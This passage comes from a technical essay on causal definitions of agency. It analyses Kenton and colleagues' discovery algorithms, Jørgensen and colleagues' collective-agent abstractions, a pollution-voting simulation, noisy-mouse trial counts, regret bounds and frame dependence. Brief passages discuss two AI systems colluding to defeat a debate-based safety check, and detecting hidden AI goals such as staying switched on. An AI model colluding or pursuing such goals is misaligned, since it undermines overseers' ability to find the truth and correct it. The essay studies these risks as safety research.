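There are then two ways to predict the result of an intervention y. We can apply it to the detailed model and translate the outcome, or we can translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction if both ways give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation, including doing nothing:

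P(τ(detailed variables) | y) = P(coarse variables | ω(y))

If the models have several solutions, the two sets of distributions must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms is the translation of some detailed intervention.

For the actor-critic program, Jørgensen and colleagues align the coarse action, state and reward with their detailed counterparts and translate everything unchanged. The variables Q, Y and W belong to no coarse variable. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic predicts:

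- r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀ for action 0
- r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁ for action 1

The actor takes action 1 if the prediction for that action is at least as high as the prediction for action 0. The coarse model has no critic, but its single agent compares the same two expressions, so it chooses the same action as the actor whatever the four probabilities are. These expressions are also the expected rewards of the two actions, so the coarse agent maximises expected reward. This is the core of the proof of Proposition 17, which states that the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model.

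The proof relies on a critic that predicts accurately for both actions. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because W depends only on the prediction for the action taken. In the original example, suppose the critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, so the actor takes action 0. The critic can't do better, because its prediction for that action is exactly right, and the actor can't do better given those predictions. Both parts are playing a best response, yet the program earns 0.26 when it could earn 0.74, and the one-agent model would wrongly predict action 1. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this case by writing accurate predictions for both actions into the critic's rule. A real critic usually has to learn them, which requires the actor to try both actions.

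The one-agent model also can't represent tampering with the critic. If an engineer forces the critic to predict 0.74 for action 0 and 0.26 for action 1, the actor will take the worse action, and no intervention in the one-agent model corresponds to the engineer's change. Even the detailed model in the proof allows only one mechanism each for Y and W, so it can't represent changes to what the actor and the critic aim at. Kenton and colleagues use those changes to find the two agents.

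Agents with the same utility are not always one agent, although the assistance game suggests they might be and Algorithm 2 assumes they are. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, as is both choosing 1. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. The sets of solutions differ, so the single-agent model is not an abstraction of the two-agent model.

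The result changes under first-mover rationality, where each agent chooses the action that would be best if the other then responded to it. Each chooses 1, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair does form a collective agent. This conclusion seems to require a rule for breaking ties. If both equilibria had a payoff of 2, one agent might choose 0 and the other 1, and they would get nothing, which would never happen if a single agent chose both actions.

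First-mover reasoning also lets the procedure detect the supplier, but not as a separate agent. A supplier that always expects the retailer to adapt would send good parts, and would switch to poor ones if it earned money only when the retailer declined to order. This gives the supplier's decision a terminal edge from its own income. But the supplier would also switch if the retailer began to profit from poor parts, which adds a terminal edge from the retailer's profit. The retailer's decision has an edge from the same profit, so the algorithm would merge the two firms into one agent.

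### When no larger agent can appear

Grouping parts together could make a set of unresponsive things look like an agent. Proposition 16 in the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues rules this out for a coarse variable under three conditions:

1. The coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
2. Translating the variable's direct causes loses no information, so different detailed values always become different coarse values.
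3. The detailed mechanisms behind the variable stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If these hold, the coarse variable's mechanism is not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting of the other coarse mechanisms results from some detailed intervention. The detailed parts' mechanisms never change, so the parts respond to their causes in the same way under all of these interventions. The translation keeps all the information about those causes, so the coarse variable also responds to its causes in the same way in every setting, which a non-trivial agent would not do.

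When a coarse model loses information, a fixed mechanism can look as if it adapts. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on below 15 degrees, and the model records only whether the room is above or below 20. In a cold climate, most readings below 20 are also below 15, so the heater is usually on for those readings. In a mild climate, most are between 15 and 20, so it is usually off. The coarse rule seems to have adapted to the climate, although the thermostat has not changed.

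Proposition 16 doesn't apply to the actor-critic program, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's. More generally, it doesn't cover any group in which one member adapts, and those are the groups people worry about. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proposition as a first example of such a theorem and propose using similar results in AI debate, a safety method in which two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the two collude, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would help. Nobody has tried this yet. Language models that adjust to each other's arguments would meet the proposition's conditions only if the modeller treated those arguments as ordinary inputs.

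### Five countries and a thousand voters

Collective agency may also come in degrees, and Jørgensen and colleagues explore this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's pollution and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is:

aq − bq² − dQ²

Each citizen gains from some domestic pollution, though the gain shrinks as pollution rises, and loses from global pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers each citizen's a. In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens play a Nash equilibrium under their country's voting rule.

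The coarse model has only five agents. Each country has a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ², and the countries play a Nash equilibrium against one another. Setting the derivative to zero gives each country's pollution:

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

A country with a larger δ cuts back more when the others pollute more. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that interventions on citizens change α but not δ. For most of the simulations, they estimate δ from cases in which only foreign citizens' preferences change. They then train a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to predict each country's α from the changes in citizens' preferences, and test it on 500 others.

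The comparison covers three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes. Under random dictator, the country picks the level that one randomly chosen citizen prefers. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would result without any intervention.

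| Voting rule | Mean absolute error of the baseline | Mean absolute error with countries as agents | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The errors are totals across the five countries. With every parameter in the middle of its range, total pollution under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is about 8.3, so an error of 0.062 is less than 1% of that total.

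For that rule, we can tell that the countries are agents without the simulation, because a sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility. The coarse model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect training. Median voting has no such guarantee, and its low error looks like evidence that a country can behave almost like an agent without anyone designing it to.

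The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coarse model can reproduce any outcome. For any five pollution levels and any values of δ, setting each country's α to 2(q + δQ) makes the formula return exactly those levels. So a low error shows only that the network can predict α from the interventions. The network receives the preference changes of all 1,000 citizens, so one country's α can depend on what happens to another country's citizens. A rule under which each country followed its neighbour's voters could give an equally low error. The definition of mechanised abstraction permits this dependence between countries because the model treats their five utilities as one variable with five components.

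The failure of random dictator is also hard to interpret. In any single vote, each country acts exactly like an agent, the chosen citizen. The network can't predict which citizen will be chosen, so it makes large errors. But a mechanised abstraction has to match the probabilities of outcomes, not each outcome, and those probabilities could be perfectly predictable even though the citizen is chosen at random. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude only that a translation for this rule is difficult to learn.

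A harder test would be to predict each country's α from its own citizens alone, then check whether the country responds to foreign pollution as the formula requires. Another useful check would be to compare the result with an equally flexible network that predicts pollution directly, without agents. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism.

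### One agent or two

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have met the same problem with flexible translations. They use causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal values to an algorithm's variables, to test whether the network carries out that algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) offers a proof that a suitable match between a network and an algorithm always exists. It then tests three increasingly complex maps: one that leaves the network's values unchanged, a linear one, and a reversible neural network. More complex maps reveal various abstractions, even in networks that can't do the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a definition that makes abstraction relative to a chosen family of maps. A claim that a coarse model is valid therefore means little until we know which translations were allowed.

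Restricting the translations would help with the voting example, but it wouldn't determine how many agents the actor-critic program contains. The program's one-agent model already uses the simplest translation, which leaves every value unchanged. The two-agent model is also valid, since any model is an abstraction of itself, so both counts are correct.

The one-agent and two-agent models predict the same result for any intervention that can be translated between them. The two-agent model can also predict what happens if an engineer replaces the critic, which the one-agent model can't. The one-agent model shows immediately that the program will try to influence the state, which is easy to miss in the two-agent model. A safety analyst would want both models, and would be wrong to conclude from the two-agent model that nothing in the program pursues reward.

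If we always preferred the model that covers more interventions, we would keep choosing more detailed models and might never treat a person or a firm as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give practical reasons for sometimes preferring a coarse model. The detailed system may be a black box, its equilibria may take too long to compute, or we may want to know how one country would react to another's policy. These reasons depend on what someone wants to predict and how much they can compute, and they are not part of the definition of an abstraction.

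Proposition 16 partly supports Kenton's expectation that merging variables preserves whether a system contains any agent. Under the proposition, a strong abstraction can't turn unresponsive parts into a responsive whole, as long as the translation between models keeps the relevant information. But a coarse model could still hide an agent that a detailed one would reveal.

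## Handling systems that adapt imperfectly

The theorem behind the two algorithms assumes that every agent plays a best response after every intervention and always breaks ties in the same way. Trained programs, animals and people do neither reliably. When a system violates these assumptions, the algorithms can miss an agent, draw meaningless arrows, or give a barely responsive system the same labels as one that responds perfectly.

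### Mice that get it partly wrong

A mouse might keep track of where the cheese usually is but ignore the ice. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse chooses left. If the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that, three times in four, the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose, the mouse keeps choosing right and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%.

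The procedure finds no agent here, although most people would say that this mouse wants cheese and doesn't understand ice. The mouse's decision rule responds to the cheese rule, so there is an arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule, and it passes the value test. For the purpose test, the experimenter installs a floor that always throws the mouse left, so its choice makes no difference. The mouse ignores the floor and still heads for whichever side usually has the cheese. Because its decision rule still responds to the cheese rule, Algorithm 1 removes the terminal label. The same happens to any mouse in this model that tracks the cheese but never responds to the floor, because the floor is the only link between its choice and the cheese.

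This verdict is defensible, because a compass needle also swings towards a hidden magnet whether or not the swing has any effect, and these experiments can't distinguish the needle from the mouse. But the verdict is the opposite for a mouse that ignores how slippery the floor is, except that it goes left out of habit whenever the floor makes its choice irrelevant. Its response to the cheese disappears in the purpose test, and the procedure returns the same game graph as for an ideal mouse, even though this mouse still goes the wrong way on a floor that reverses its choices.

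A mouse that adapts in the wrong direction also counts as an agent. It goes left when the cheese is usually on the right, and right when the cheese is usually on the left. As long as it stops responding when its choice makes no difference, it passes both tests, because they check whether the policy changes, not whether the change helps. This confused mouse behaves exactly like one that dislikes cheese, so the procedure can't distinguish them.

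### Beliefs that experience never corrects

A system can also fail to respond to a change because its own choices keep it from observing the change. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who acts on her causal beliefs and revises them when results contradict them. In what the paper calls a steady state, she takes the action that is best given her beliefs, and its results fit those beliefs. The beliefs can still be false, because she never sees the results of the actions she didn't take.

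Suppose a mouse is certain that going left never leads to cheese but is unsure how often going right does. It goes right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. When the experimenter swaps the probabilities for the two sides, the mouse gets the cheese only 30% of the time. It concludes that going right has become less rewarding but keeps doing it, because it still believes that going left never works. Its policy doesn't change, so the graph has no arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy, and the method doesn't identify the mouse as an agent even though it is choosing the best action given its beliefs. An experimenter could force the mouse to go left occasionally during training, but that would change what the mouse learns as well as test it.

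*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes games in which each player has private beliefs about the causal structure and about the other players' beliefs. A modeller could use such a game to describe the mouse if they knew what it believed, but nobody running the experiment knows that in advance.

Slow learners cause a milder version of the problem. The algorithms compare settled policies, and the formalism doesn't represent the learning process. If a mouse closes 1% of the remaining gap to its new policy in each round, it has closed 63% of the original gap after 100 rounds. An experimenter who stops there will underestimate the mouse's response and may not detect it.

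### Policies that change for no reason

The opposite error occurs when a policy changes even though the intervention created no incentive for the change. This is common with trained networks, because two training runs in the same environment can produce different policies if they start from different random weights. These differences are largest when the choice does not affect the reward, as in the purpose test, because the reward then favours neither option during training.

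With deterministic rules, the purpose test for the mouse has eight settings, which combine two floors where its choice has no effect with four cheese rules. Suppose the experimenter does one training run in each setting, and each run settles on left or right with equal probability. The experimenter keeps the terminal label only if all four runs on the first floor agree and all four on the second floor agree. The probability of this is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so the experimenter would wrongly remove the label about 98% of the time.

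Training the system many times in each setting prevents chance differences between runs from being mistaken for adaptation. Algorithm 1 compares distributions, so if half the runs go left in every setting, it finds no difference. Using the same random starting weights throughout takes less compute, but the result then describes one set of starting weights instead of the training method.

Some training methods fail even with unlimited runs. The simplest kind of policy-gradient learning strengthens whatever action came before a reward. If there is cheese everywhere, it strengthens whichever choice the mouse happens to make most often early on, until the mouse always makes that choice. If there is no cheese anywhere, the mouse's policy stays at 50-50. Across many runs, mice go right half the time in both cases, but with cheese everywhere each mouse ends up always going the same way, while with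 no cheese each still chooses at random. An experimenter would therefore remove the label after comparing whole policies, but keep it after comparing only how often mice go right.

### One difference is enough

Leave-one-out discovery draws an arrow if any single pair of interventions produces a difference. Suppose a mouse goes right in 15 of the 16 deterministic settings, and goes left only when the floor puts it where it chose and the cheese is on the left. That one exception gives its decision rule arrows from both the cheese rule and the floor rule, so the mouse passes the tests and gets the same game graph as a mouse that makes the best choice in every setting.

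This follows from the ordinary meaning of a causal arrow, which records that one thing depends on another but not how much.

In the purpose test, however, the same principle can disqualify a system, because a single difference that remains in any setting where the choice has no effect is enough to remove the terminal label. Suppose a well-trained mouse makes the best choice whenever its choice matters, but when it doesn't, the mouse goes right 51% of the time if the cheese is on the right and 49% if it is on the left. This slight lean towards the cheese means that the mouse is not an agent under the exact definition.

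People have habits like this. Someone who knows that a lift's "close door" button is disconnected may still press it more often when in a hurry. Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that humans are agents therefore seems to require ignoring small leftover responses, which the exact definition doesn't do.

### Counting trials for a noisy mouse

To see how much data the tests need, suppose the mouse is neither optimal nor fixed but noisy, and goes right with probability

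logistic(b × advantage), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The advantage is the extra probability of getting the cheese by going right rather than left, which is 0.4 with the original settings and −0.4 when the experimenter reverses the cheese's placement. The number b measures how strongly the advantage affects the mouse's choice. At b = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as b grows its behavior approaches that of the ideal mouse.

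If b = 1, the mouse goes right with probability 0.599 before the reversal and 0.401 after it. The usual approximate formula for the number of trials needed in each of the two conditions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)) / (P₁ − P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the two probabilities, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives 7.85 × 0.481/0.0390, or about 97 trials per condition.

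If b = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.510 and 0.490, and the formula gives about 9,800 trials per condition. For weak preferences, n is close to 98/b², so halving b roughly quadruples the number of trials.

These figures are for a single comparison, but checking for one arrow can take 192 comparisons, as calculated earlier. Keeping the overall risk of a false arrow at 5% would raise the number of trials from 97 to about 250.

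Stronger interventions require fewer trials. If the floor always puts the mouse where it chose and the cheese is certain to be on one side, moving the cheese to the other side changes the advantage from 1 to −1. The experiment then needs about 15 trials per condition for the mouse with b = 1 and about 1,570 for the mouse with b = 0.1. This is a practical reason to want the fifth assumption, that an experimenter can impose any deterministic rule.

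The computing time each trial takes depends on where the randomness comes from. If training always produces the same noisy policy, the experimenter can train one program per condition and watch each one choose 97 times, which takes almost no computing time. But if 60% of training runs produce a program that always goes right and the other 40% produce one that always goes left, watching one program a thousand times shows only which kind it is. To learn how the training process responds to the cheese, the experimenter needs a new training run for each observation. That means 194 runs across the two conditions for b = 1, and about 19,600 for b = 0.1. At an hour per run, the first experiment takes eight days of computing and the second more than two years.

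### Choosing a threshold

Under the exact definition, the mouse with b = 0.1 is as much an agent as the ideal mouse, because its policy changes. But with a realistic number of trials, nobody could tell it from a mouse that chooses at random. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance how small a difference must be to be ignored.

Suppose the threshold is five percentage points. With the original floor and cheese, reversing the cheese moves the choice probability by that much only if b is at least 0.25. With the stronger intervention, b needs to be only 0.1. A mouse with b = 0.15 therefore gets an arrow only with the stronger intervention, so a threshold means little unless the experimenter also specifies the interventions. Leaving out an arrow also requires evidence, and a standard equivalence test needs about 1,700 trials per condition to show that a difference is smaller than five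 points.

Lowering the threshold makes arrows easier to find, but it also makes it easier for leftover habits to remove terminal labels. Raising it lets people with harmless habits count as agents, but it also hides weak responses to real incentives. An experimenter could use a different threshold for each test, but would then have to justify both.

With any such threshold, the boundary between agents and other things depends partly on convention. The convention can be reasonable, as when a safety analyst ignores responses too small to cause harm. But two experimenters with the same variables, interventions and data could choose different thresholds and so disagree about whether a system is an agent. The exact version of the rule was supposed to prevent such disagreements.

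### Replacing optimality with bounded regret

Behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. These include optimal behaviour, perfect generalisation to new environments, full observability and an observer who can design the environments, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which considers them unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. It therefore matters how much of the theory still holds when behaviour is not optimal.

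The simplest relaxation is to let an agent choose any policy within some margin ε of the best, which economists call satisficing. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of agency allows this because it accepts any list of acceptable policies for each setting. With ε = 0.1, the mouse may choose freely on a floor where going right has an advantage of 0.08, but must go right at least three times in four when the advantage is 0.4. The lists grow with ε, and at ε = 1 every policy is acceptable in every setting. Jørgensen and colleagues leave studying alternatives to best response in detail for future work.

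Thumm (2025), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, studied games where a leader moves first and a follower responds. The players could reason at different levels of a hierarchy that runs from observation through intervention to counterfactuals. In more than 50 simulations and some constructed examples, differences in reasoning level gave no player a strategic advantage when players were fully rational. There was also no advantage when followers were satisficing, meaning they settled for nearly optimal moves, and their instincts already agreed with optimal play. The study is about strategic advantage, and it doesn't show whether an outsider could identify imperfect players from their responses.

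Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result about systems that adapt well but not perfectly. They measure imperfection by regret, which is the expected utility a policy loses compared with the best available one. Their conditions are:

- There is one decision and one utility, and the utility function is known.
- The decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect the utility, as when a program predicts something it can't change.
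- The best policy depends on the environment.
- The system's regret stays below some bound δ after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips a variable without reference to any other variable.

For almost all such tasks, an observer who knows the system's policy after each intervention can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact when δ is 0, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. It may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

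An observer can learn about a program's environment from its policy. Suppose a program only has to guess which side the cheese is on, and scores 1 if it is correct. The cheese is on the right with some unknown probability q. An experimenter moves it to the left with probability m and otherwise leaves it alone, so the chance that it is on the right is (1 − m)q. A perfect guesser switches its guess from right to left when this chance falls to one half. If it switches at m = 4/9, then q must be 0.9. A guesser with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch when the chance is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so from a switch at m = 4/9 the observer could conclude only that q lies between 0.81 and 0.99.

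This result supports the idea behind the adaptation rule, because it shows that adapting well to many different changes requires knowledge of how the world works. But it doesn't fix the procedure. The mouse on ice violates the second condition because the mouse's choice affects its position, although Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases. More importantly, they start with a known decision and a known utility, which the procedure is supposed to find.

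Bounded regret can, however, replace part of the proof by Kenton and colleagues. In the step that swaps rewards of 1 and 0, a system with regret below δ picks the option that starts with reward 1 with probability greater than 1 − δ before the swap and less than δ after it, so its policy must change if δ is at most ½. In this test the mouse with b = 1 has a regret of 0.27 and the mouse with b = 0.1 has a regret of 0.475, so even the second mouse gets its arrow if the experimenter collects enough data.

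A limit on regret isn't enough for the purpose test, because every policy has zero regret when the choice has no effect, so the limit doesn't restrict what the system does. The test works if the system's choice depends only on how much better each option is than the others. The noisy mouse meets this condition, because neither direction has an advantage when its choice has no effect, and it then goes right half the time whatever happens to the cheese. With exact distributions, the algorithms therefore label the noisy mouse correctly for every b other than 0, including negative values, which make it adapt backwards. The mouse that ignores the ice fails the condition.

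This argument follows the steps of the published proof for a single-decision agent but is not a published theorem. It suggests that the assumption of optimal play is easier to relax than the assumption about ties. A trained network could easily have low regret and still change its behaviour for no reason when little is at stake.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to systems that act on their environment over many steps. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the system can observe all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot's goal could be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer. For every such goal, the system's probability of success must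 be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The policy of any system that meets this standard determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the mouse ends up where it chose with probability P = 0.75, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 when n = 50 and 0.05 when n = 200. The estimates come from offering the system either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues.

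The standard can be looser in practice. Agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions all failed completely on some goals, which makes the formula useless. But the average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This theorem is further from the adaptation rule than the earlier one, because the goals change while the environment stays the same. A fixed program that can reach any room in a building could meet the standard and still walk into a wall after someone moved a door. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also prove that if a system is optimal only for immediate results, nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy, and the mouse on ice makes only one choice before it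 gets its result.

A variation of the method helps with the mouse that misunderstands its world. If a system does nearly as well as possible when judged by its own model of the environment instead of the true one, the same method recovers the system's model. For systems that pursue longer goals, this could distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal, which the adaptation rule can't do. But it assumes that the system has a model and acts almost consistently with it.

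### Scoring instead of labelling

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the need for optimality by giving a score instead of a label. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they find the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, these policies have the same form as the noisy mouse, with a "rationality parameter" in place of b. The score is

average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of options)

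for whichever of these policies predicts the system best. With the original floor and cheese, the ideal mouse scores 0.69, the noisy mouse with b = 1 scores 0.020 and the one with b = 0.1 scores 0.0002. The researchers interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, and the trial counts above fit this. For weak preferences, the number of trials per condition is about 2 divided by the score.

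The score also fell smoothly in their experiments on a small grid where the agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. Measured against the environment's own reward, the score was 2.4 for a policy that took a random step 10% of the time, 0.20 with 50% random steps, and 0.008 with 90%.

The score reflects behaviour only in the conditions tested, so a mouse that always goes right, even after the cheese has moved, scores the full 0.69 with the original settings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying the measure to interventions but leave this to future work. We can easily do this for the mouse by fitting a single rationality parameter to both cheese positions at once. The mouse that always goes right then scores 0, while the ideal mouse still scores 0.69.

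The mouse that ignores the ice scores 0.69 if only the cheese moves, 0.37 if the floor also reverses most choices in one test out of ten, and 0 if the floor does so in half the tests. These scores seem to describe the mouse better than a flat yes or no, though someone has to decide how often each intervention should occur.

The measure gives a mouse that avoids the cheese the same goal-directedness score as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying the score by the sign of the mouse's performance relative to chance would distinguish the two.

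Unlike the adaptation rule, the measure can't discover which variables are decisions, even if it scores every candidate in turn. If the ideal mouse always goes right, its position is on the right 75% of the time. Treated as a decision aimed at getting the cheese, the position scores 0.13, more than six times the noisy mouse's score for its own choice. Varying the cheese doesn't help, because the mouse switches sides and its position follows. The adaptation rule handles this case correctly because it holds the mouse's policy fixed while the cheese moves, and the floor's rule doesn't change.

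The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the decision scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. This holds when the measure considers every possible utility function over each variable. The mouse therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas the value test in Algorithm 1 labels only the cheese a utility.

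## Checking whether the boundary survives a change of variables

In the model of the mouse on ice, the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable. Those labels depend on the modeller including both variables. Without the cheese, the same procedure would have found that the mouse was aiming for a position. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, and acknowledge that "decision" and "utility" only have meaning relative to one.

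They describe two general effects of omitting a variable from the model. If a utility is missing but some of its direct causes are present, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If a decision is missing but some of its direct effects are present, the algorithms label those effects as decisions.

Both effects arise because the experimenter can hold fixed only the variables in the model. A decision-maker outside the model can still adapt during the experiment, which changes whatever its decision affects. A goal outside the model stays in place, so the agent still has a reason to care about anything that leads to it.

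### The thermometer

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. The algorithms label the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility, which leaves the thermometer as a chance variable.

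A modeller who isn't interested in the blueprint might include only the thermometer and its correctness. If the scale changes, the designer changes the blueprint and the factory makes a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision in this model. If the modeller instead includes only the blueprint and the thermometer, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility.

Kenton and colleagues say there is no contradiction here, because "the mechanism for the thermometer" means different things in different models. In a model that includes the blueprint, it is the factory's way of turning blueprints into thermometers, and in a model without the blueprint, it is the probability of each kind of thermometer being made. If a country switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the factory follows blueprints as before but makes a different kind of thermometer, so the first mechanism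 stays the same and the second changes.

### Seven models of one mouse

The mouse example is also a chain of three variables. A modeller can include one, two or all three of them, which gives seven possible models. The table shows the result of applying the rule to each model, for an ideal mouse that goes left when its choice makes no difference. Anything outside the model keeps its original setting (p = 0.75 and q = 0.9).

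| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position and cheese | choice | cheese |
| Choice and cheese | choice | cheese |
| Choice and position | choice | position |
| Position and cheese | position | cheese |
| Any one variable alone | none | none |

The algorithms find no agent in a model with one variable, because its only mechanism has no other mechanism to respond to.

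When the graph includes only the mouse's choice and the cheese, the cheese's mechanism combines the effects of the floor and the cheese's placement. It gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese for going right and 30% for going left. If the experimenter swaps these chances, the mouse switches sides. If its choice has no effect on the cheese, the mouse goes left whatever the chance of cheese, so the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the choice's mechanism is terminal.

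If the model includes only the choice and the position, the experimenter can change the floor but not the cheese. The cheese is still usually on the right, so the mouse goes left instead of right on a floor that usually sends it to the opposite side. The value test can't show that position is only a means to the cheese, because position has no children in this model. When the floor alone determines where the mouse ends up, the mouse always goes left, so the arrow also passes the purpose test.

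If the only variables are the mouse's position and the cheese, the mechanism for position is the probability that the mouse ends up on each side. It ends up on the right 75% of the time at first, and 25% of the time after the experimenter moves the cheese to the left. If there is cheese on both sides or neither, the mouse always heads left, so it ends up on the right 25% of the time. Position therefore counts as a decision, even though the mouse slips one time in four.

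The boundary between agent and environment moves with the labels. The ice is part of the environment when the model includes the choice, but when the model leaves it out, the slipping becomes part of whatever determines the position, which puts the ice on the agent's side of the boundary.

The choice is a decision and the cheese is a utility in every model that contains them and at least one other variable. Only the label of the position, which lies between them, changes from model to model, and it can be any of the three. The thermometer's label varies in the same way.

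A modeller can always extend the chain, and doing so tests the existing labels. Suppose we add the mouse's hunger after it eats. If the mouse wants cheese only to relieve hunger, it will stop caring where the cheese is once eating no longer affects hunger, and the cheese will lose its utility label. A mouse that likes the taste will keep responding, so the cheese will keep its label. We could also add a manager who instructs the thermometer's designer. If the designer only carries out instructions, the blueprint stops being a decision once the manager is in the model. It remains a decision if the designer would adapt without the manager.

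### Whether there is still an agent

Zachary Kenton expected that reducing the number of variables might change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether there is an agent. The table seems to support him if we ignore the models with one variable, which cannot represent both an action and its effect.

However, the table depends on the settings of variables left out of the model. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A model with all three variables still finds an agent, because the experimenter can move the cheese and give the mouse a reason to care about the floor. If the model contains only the choice and the position, the cheese remains equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse has no reason to respond to the floor. The procedure then finds no agent, even though the mouse is the same.

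The model with only the position and the cheese fails in a similar way. If the floor sends the mouse left or right at random, its position doesn't respond to the cheese, however much the mouse wants it. So if a two-variable model includes the mouse's position, whether it contains an agent depends on a setting outside the model.

Near these settings, the agent becomes harder to detect. For example, an experimenter could test the noisy mouse with b = 1 by comparing a floor that always sends it where it chose with one that always sends it to the opposite side. Detecting the response takes about 23 trials per condition if the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but about 1,570 if it is on the right 55% of the time. Including the cheese in the model would let the experimenter strengthen the incentive.

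The mouse that sees the cheese before it moves is a simpler counterexample. Its move directly affects whether it gets the cheese, so if we leave out that outcome, only the cheese's side and the mouse's move remain. The move has no effects in this model, so it can't be a decision, and there is no agent at any setting. The first of the two general effects therefore needs the qualification that a cause of the missing utility can take over the utility label only if the decision affects that cause.

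A large model can also fail to identify an agent. If the mouse doesn't care about its paw prints, a hundred variables describing them won't show that the mouse is an agent.

In most of these failures, the model breaks one of the weaker conditions that Kenton and colleagues give for finding a decision, such as the requirement to include the utility or a step towards it. Their expectation is more plausible for models that meet these conditions, but it isn't true for every choice of variables.

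This is a problem for researchers who suspect that a system has a hidden goal, because they can't include a goal they don't know about. They can include things that are useful for many goals, such as money, computing power or whether the system stays switched on. The procedure may then find an agent, as it did with only the mouse's choice and position. But it may label money a utility when the system only wants it for something else.

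Leaving variables out can also make an agent appear in cases where Proposition 16 doesn't apply. For example, the language model that controls the heating can become an agent when the modeller leaves the engineer's message out of the graph.

### Relative or arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They claim that each of these four properties depends on a commitment "whose choice is arbitrary".

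Niels Bohr illustrated the problem of where to draw a boundary with a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or not. Similarly, a learning program's boundary could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can change basic quantities, including which policy is optimal.

Abel and colleagues, who rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action, claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent and another "refutes the presence of an agent". The thermometer example doesn't show this, because all three modellers find an agent and disagree only about the labels. The mouse example does, if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. So Abel and colleagues are right on this point, and their claim conflicts with what Kenton and colleagues expect.

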